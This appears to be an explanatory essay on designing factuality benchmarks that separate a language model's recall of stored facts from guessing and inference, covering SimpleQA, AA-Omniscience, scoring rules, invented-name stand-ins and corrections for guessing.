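Reasoning can help with an arbitrary fact only if the model has stored at least part of it. If a model has stored Ingrid Halvorsen's birthday but can't produce it immediately, recalling other facts about her may help it do so. Li's results are consistent with this. Across 30 pairs of models with and without reasoning, those with reasoning scored only 2.3 points higher on average. The benefit was largest in tiers 3 and 4 and disappeared in tier 7, where models have probably stored few of the answers. The average also includes models that refused more often when they reasoned, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which lost 11 points.

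Derivable facts often depend on stored ones, as the weekday of Halvorsen's birth depends on the date. If reasoning improves a model's answers about derivable facts, it may have helped with recall, calculation or both.

A higher score with reasoning is therefore not evidence that a kind of fact is derivable, unless the model can't have stored the answers.

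## How to build a test that scores the two separately

SimpleQA, SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience are well-known tests of what models can answer without searching. Most of their questions are about obscure facts, many of which are arbitrary. But none measures how often a model could be right without having stored the fact, and each mixes questions that differ greatly in how easy they are to guess.

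*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions, each with a single short answer that two people found independently. Question writers had to try each question on four OpenAI models and could keep it only if at least one got it wrong. About 33% of the answers are dates, 24% people, 15% numbers and 10% places.

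*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cuts SimpleQA down to 1,000 questions. It removes wrong and ambiguous questions and many near-duplicates (SimpleQA had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities). It labels 3.7% of the remaining questions as requiring reasoning and 7.3% as requiring several steps. One multi-step question asks for the age gap between the painter George Frederic Watts and his first wife, Ellen Terry, which follows from their birth dates. The labels don't cover answers that a model could guess from a name.

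The testing company Artificial Analysis wanted to test professional knowledge instead of trivia. For *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), it had GPT-5 write 6,000 questions from authoritative sources in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now lists 3,000.

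Models have improved quickly on this test. The highest accuracy in November 2025 was 39%. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 79%, on a harder set of questions. In Haas and colleagues' September 2025 results for SimpleQA Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 55.3% right and GPT-5 got 50.9%. The 13 models they tested had about the same average score on SimpleQA Verified as on the original SimpleQA.

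### How far guessing gets a model

A weak model's score is a rough upper limit on how often it guesses correctly. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, answered 99% of SimpleQA's questions and got 8.6% of them right. It probably recalled some of those answers, so its rate of correct guesses must have been lower. On SimpleQA Verified, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered 84% of the questions and got 12% of those right. Stronger models know more about names and historical periods, so they can probably guess better.

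Haas and colleagues accept a range of answers to many numerical questions, up to about 5% either side of the correct value for very large numbers. Even with that 5% margin, someone who knows only that a number lies between one million and ten million has roughly a 4% chance of guessing acceptably.

Guess rates seem to vary more in AA-Omniscience. One of Jackson and colleagues' example questions is which county in Arkansas contained a farm at issue in a 1963 court case. Arkansas has 75 counties, so a random guess would be right about 1% of the time. Another example is which option in CPython, the standard version of the Python programming language, does the same as the setting PYTHONPYCACHEPREFIX. A programmer could probably work out the answer, pycache_prefix, from the question.

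*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a test that keeps only questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia, so models have probably seen each fact in training. This makes wrong answers easier to interpret, but not right ones, because a model could infer many of the facts in Wikipedia.

### How the tests score guesses and abstentions

All three tests distinguish right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, but they combine them differently. SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified use an F-score:

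F = 2 × right / (2 × right + 2 × wrong + abstained)

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score rewards a model for guessing when it is more than 50% sure, but the formula also rewards less certain guesses. Answering a question instead of abstaining adds 1 to the denominator and, if the chance of being right is q, adds 2q to the numerator on average. A guess therefore raises the expected score whenever q is more than half the current F-score. For example, a model with an F-score of 40% gains from any guess that has more than a 20% chance of being right.

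AA-Omniscience uses a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Applying both methods to two models from Haas and colleagues' results shows how much the choice matters:

| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) | F-score | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 64.5 | 28.3 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8 | 69.1 | 3.1 | 28.2 | −41.3 |

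The F-scores are almost identical, although Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more than four times as many wrong answers.

A net score penalizes blind guessing but still rewards good inference. If a model has a 60% chance of correctly guessing someone's nationality from their name, each guess earns 0.2 points on average. A model can therefore get a high net score partly by inferring answers.

### Choosing and sorting the questions

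To score recall and inference separately, an evaluator can start by grouping questions by relation, such as birthday, nationality or check digit, because questions about the same relation tend to be about equally easy to guess. Topics and answer types are too broad. For example, SimpleQA Verified gives the answer type "place" to a question about which university David Hibbett attended. A question about someone's country of birth would get the same label, though it is usually much easier to guess.

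Even a single relation can be too broad to score as one category. When Yue and Vance used strict judges to train Llama 3.1 8B to abstain, it stopped naming the capitals of most former states but refused at most 6% of the present-day capitals it knew. Overall, models trained with strict judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, about the same as the 26.6 for models whose right answers the researchers had rejected at random. The overall rate didn't reveal the difference between former and present-day states, and a combined score for capitals might not either.

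Within each relation, the evaluator needs subjects from several ranges of fact frequency, to see whether accuracy rises with frequency, as it should if the model is recalling the answers. It is best to draw the subjects at random. All three tests instead favoured questions that models got wrong. This removes well-known facts along with easy guesses, so the scores don't show what share of birthdays, for example, a model knows.

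Selecting hard questions may also put some models at a disadvantage. Haas and colleagues preferred questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all missed. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on SimpleQA Verified than on SimpleQA, and the next two Claude models lost 4.0 and 4.4 points, while OpenAI's o4-mini gained 2.9. The newer Gemini models barely changed, so the selection can't fully explain these differences.

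### Measuring the guess rate with invented names

The filters behind LAMA-UHN and PRISM separate out questions whose answers a model could guess, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* leaves out many such questions. A test that scores both abilities should keep these questions and measure how often a model guesses the answers.

The simplest way is to hide the subject and ask for the nationality of "a violinist". This shows how far a model gets by giving a common answer, but it misses the clues in names. Invented names include those clues, but an invented person has no nationality, so there is no right answer to score. The evaluator can solve this by pairing each real person with an invented stand-in:

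1. Take a real person whose nationality is on record, for example a Norwegian violinist called Ingrid Halvorsen.
2. Invent a name with similar clues, such as Solveig Halvorsen, and check that it doesn't belong to anyone well known.
3. Ask the model for the stand-in's nationality and tell it to always give its best guess.
4. Count the guess as correct if it matches the real person's nationality.

The guess rate is the share of guesses that are correct. The instruction in step 3 matters because Wang and Song told their models to use only the text, and the models never gave a country for a made-up name.

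This method is imperfect because two Norwegian surnames may not be equally good clues, and a model may treat an unfamiliar name differently than a familiar one. The evaluator can check for these problems by asking about real people who almost certainly don't appear in the training text, such as the Florida voters in Dasanaike's study. Birthdays don't require an experiment because the guess rate is 1 in 365.

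The guess rate is also a result in its own right, because it measures how well the model infers nationalities from names. Each relation therefore gets two scores, one for inference and one for recall.

### Exceptions and unseen cases

Tests of names and nationalities should include many people like Daniel Ceccaldi, whose names suggest the wrong answer. Guessing from the name fails on these exceptions, so a model's accuracy on them is close to its recall. The evaluator should choose exceptions whose facts appear about as often as those of people whose names suggest the right answer, because otherwise a difference in fame could look like a difference in guessing.

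There are exceptions outside names too. One example from Jackson and colleagues is the question of who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. It was Carl Ginet, but a model that relies on association would probably name Alvin Goldman, who made it famous.

For facts that follow from a rule, the evaluator should use cases that can't have been in the training text. With a program, the evaluator can generate twelve random digits and ask for the ISBN check digit, or invent a family and ask who is whose grandmother. The model can't have stored these answers, so a right answer shows that it applied the rule, apart from lucky guesses (one in ten for a check digit). The question should supply every fact needed to apply the rule.

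Published questions can end up in the training text of later models. A fixed list of birthdays is harder to replace than random digits, so it makes sense to keep most of it secret. Jackson and colleagues released 10% of their questions. When Artificial Analysis compared 86 models on the public and private parts in October 2026, the average difference was only 0.2 points, which suggests the public questions had not yet given models much of an advantage.

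### Reporting errors and abstentions

The clearest way to report results is to give the percentages of all questions that a model got right, got wrong and declined. Ratios can mislead, such as Artificial Analysis's "hallucination rate", which divides wrong answers by all answers that weren't right. Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy of 79% and net score of 67 imply that it was wrong on about 12% of all questions, but its hallucination rate would be about 57%, because the rate counts only the 21% of questions it didn't get right.

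Suppose Fable 5.2 started to correctly answer an additional 1% of the questions, all of them ones it now declines. It would make no more errors, but its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%. The company's overall Intelligence Index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, so this improvement would slightly lower the model's score on the index.

A model can also get a low hallucination rate by abstaining on almost everything. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, 8%, but judging by its name it has only 1.7 billion parameters, and a model that small is unlikely to know many of the answers.

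Running the test again with an instruction to always answer shows how many right answers the model withheld the first time. The stand-ins show how many of those answers could be guesses.

### Correcting a score for guessing

If a model answers every question, its accuracy a and guess rate g give an estimate of how many facts it recalled:

recalled share = (a − g) / (1 − g)

This rearranges the formula that relates accuracy to guessing and fact frequency. As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose that a model gets 80% of nationalities and 40% of birthdays right, and that the stand-ins give a guess rate of 60% for nationalities:

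| | Right (%) | Guess rate | Calculation | Recalled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 80 | 60% | (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) | 50 |
| Birthday | 40 | 1 in 365 | (0.4 − 0.0027) / (1 − 0.0027) | 40 |

The model got twice as many nationalities as birthdays right, but correcting for guessing reduced the gap from 40 points to 10.

Even that gap could be due to chance if the test is small. With 200 questions, the 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points at 95% confidence. The correction divides that margin by 1 − g, or 0.4, which widens it to 14 points. If the guess rate comes from 200 stand-ins, the uncertainty in that rate raises the margin to about 16 points. For birthdays the margin is only 7 points, because the correction hardly changes the figure.

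The 10-point difference between the two kinds of fact therefore has a margin of error of about 18 points, so the evaluator can't say which kind the model recalls better. Reducing that margin to 10 points would take just over 600 questions of each kind and as many stand-ins. Measuring recall takes more questions when a relation is easier to guess.

### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that the model guesses correctly at rate g on the facts it can't recall. This may not be true even if the evaluator has measured g perfectly. In the example, 60 out of 100 people have the nationality their name suggests. Suppose the model always gives that nationality unless it recalls a different one. It then gets those 60 right whether or not it has stored anything about them, so to reach 80 it must also have recalled 20 of the 40 exceptions.

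The score doesn't show how many of the 60 typical people's nationalities the model has stored. The model could know anywhere from 20% of all the nationalities in the test, if it has stored none of those 60, to 80%, if it has stored them all. The formula's answer of 50% is right only if the model has stored the same share of typical people's nationalities as of exceptions. That is reasonable if both groups' facts appear equally often in the training data, but biographers may be more likely to mention a nationality when it is unexpected.

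Abstentions cause a different problem, because the formula subtracts lucky guesses that the model never made. The evaluator can instead estimate the number of lucky guesses from the number of unlucky ones:

recalled share = right − wrong × g / (1 − g)

Suppose the model gets 70% of nationalities right, gets 10% wrong and abstains on 20%. If 60% of its guesses are right, it should make 1.5 lucky guesses for each unlucky one. The 10% of wrong answers therefore imply 15% lucky guesses, which leaves 55% recalled. The first formula would give only 25%. The new one still assumes that the model doesn't choose when to guess. A model that abstains when a name gives no clue will guess correctly more than 60% of the time, so 55% would be too high.

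A model can also misstate a fact it has stored. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each question six times, and counted an answer as known if the model was right every time. Then they changed the prompt. Even when it asked for factual and precise answers, the models got 4% to 12% of the known answers wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, changed its answer about Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. When the prompt began with three wrong answers to other questions, the error rate reached 24% for one model.

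If a model gets 10% of its stored facts wrong in this way, the formula underestimates how much it has stored. In the example, the formula gives 50% for nationalities when the true figure is about 67%, and 40% for birthdays when the true figure is 44%. The same error rate distorts the estimate more where guessing is easier. These were small models, and some of the prompts were meant to mislead them, so current models may make such errors less often. Asking each question in several wordings would show how much these errors matter for a particular model.

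However, consistent answers to a repeated question don't prove that the model has stored the fact, because a model that guesses "Norwegian" from the name Halvorsen may well give that answer six times out of six.

### Stating the penalty in the question

A net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, but the model may not know that. Kalai and colleagues propose putting the scoring rule in the question itself. The question tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

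p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so the stated threshold is also the point at which it pays to answer. Some national exams in India penalize mistakes in a similar way, and the American SAT used to. For the two kinds of guess in the example, the expected scores are:

| Stated threshold (%) | Cost of a mistake | Nationality guess, 60% likely to be right | Birthday guess |
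|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.003 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.20 | −0.99 |
| 75 | 3 | −0.60 | −2.99 |
| 90 | 9 | −3.00 | −8.97 |

A model that accurately judges its chance of being right should stop guessing birthdays once wrong answers carry a real penalty, and stop guessing nationalities once the threshold passes 60%.

Kalai and colleagues tried these four thresholds on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but still answered too often. At 75% and 90%, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

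The researchers then tried to reduce hallucination by having the model answer each question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. When the question didn't mention scoring, this cut errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated a penalty, the method raised every model's score at every penalty level. With no penalty, abstaining had no benefit, so the model chose the better of its two answers instead, which also raised its score.

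One objection is that any threshold is arbitrary, because some errors do more harm than others and an evaluator can't know which kind of question users will ask. A made-up meaning for an acronym, for example, does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. Kalai and colleagues agree that the harm depends on the context, so they want the test to state the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty isn't stated, a cautious model and a bold one may both be following sensible rules about when to answer, and their scores depend on which rule happens to match the evaluator's. A model that is given the penalty can adjust to it, so one model can do best at every threshold.

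A harsh penalty for wrong answers can also make a model that never answers look knowledgeable. Such a model would have scored zero on AA-Omniscience in November 2025, enough for fourth place among 36 models. Jackson and colleagues suggest subtracting only half a point per mistake. Fable 5.2's score of 67 makes the problem less noticeable at the top of the table, but weaker models can still rank below one that always abstains. Publishing accuracy alongside the net score avoids confusing abstention with knowledge.

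Kalai and colleagues themselves call the division into right, wrong and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy". It scores a birthday that is off by one day the same as one that is off by six months, and gives no extra credit to a model that makes clear it is guessing. People also rarely tell a model how serious a mistake would be, so its behaviour under a stated rule may differ from its behaviour in ordinary use. An evaluator who cares about ordinary use should also ask the questions without the rule.

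The rule's main limitation in separating recall from inference is that it rewards confidence from any source. If a name makes a nationality 95% certain, a well-calibrated model will answer at all four thresholds even if it has stored nothing about the person. The rule can discourage guessing birthdays, but the evaluator still needs stand-ins and exceptions to detect guessed nationalities.

### Unrelated facts for testing removal

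Arbitrary facts are also useful for testing methods meant to make a model forget something. Deeb and Roger, in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), point out that a model can often guess a fact from more general information. Anyone who knows what the World Health Organization is can rule out a founding date a million years ago, so a good guess at the date doesn't show that the model still stores it.

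Deeb and Roger therefore chose facts that can't be deduced from one another, such as the birthdays of unrelated people. A model that had lost the fact that Carol is Ann's grandmother could deduce it again from the facts that Beth is Ann's mother and Carol is Beth's mother. But the birthdays a model still knows give no clue to the ones it should have forgotten, so if it gets clearly more than one in 365 of those right, it still contains some of the information.
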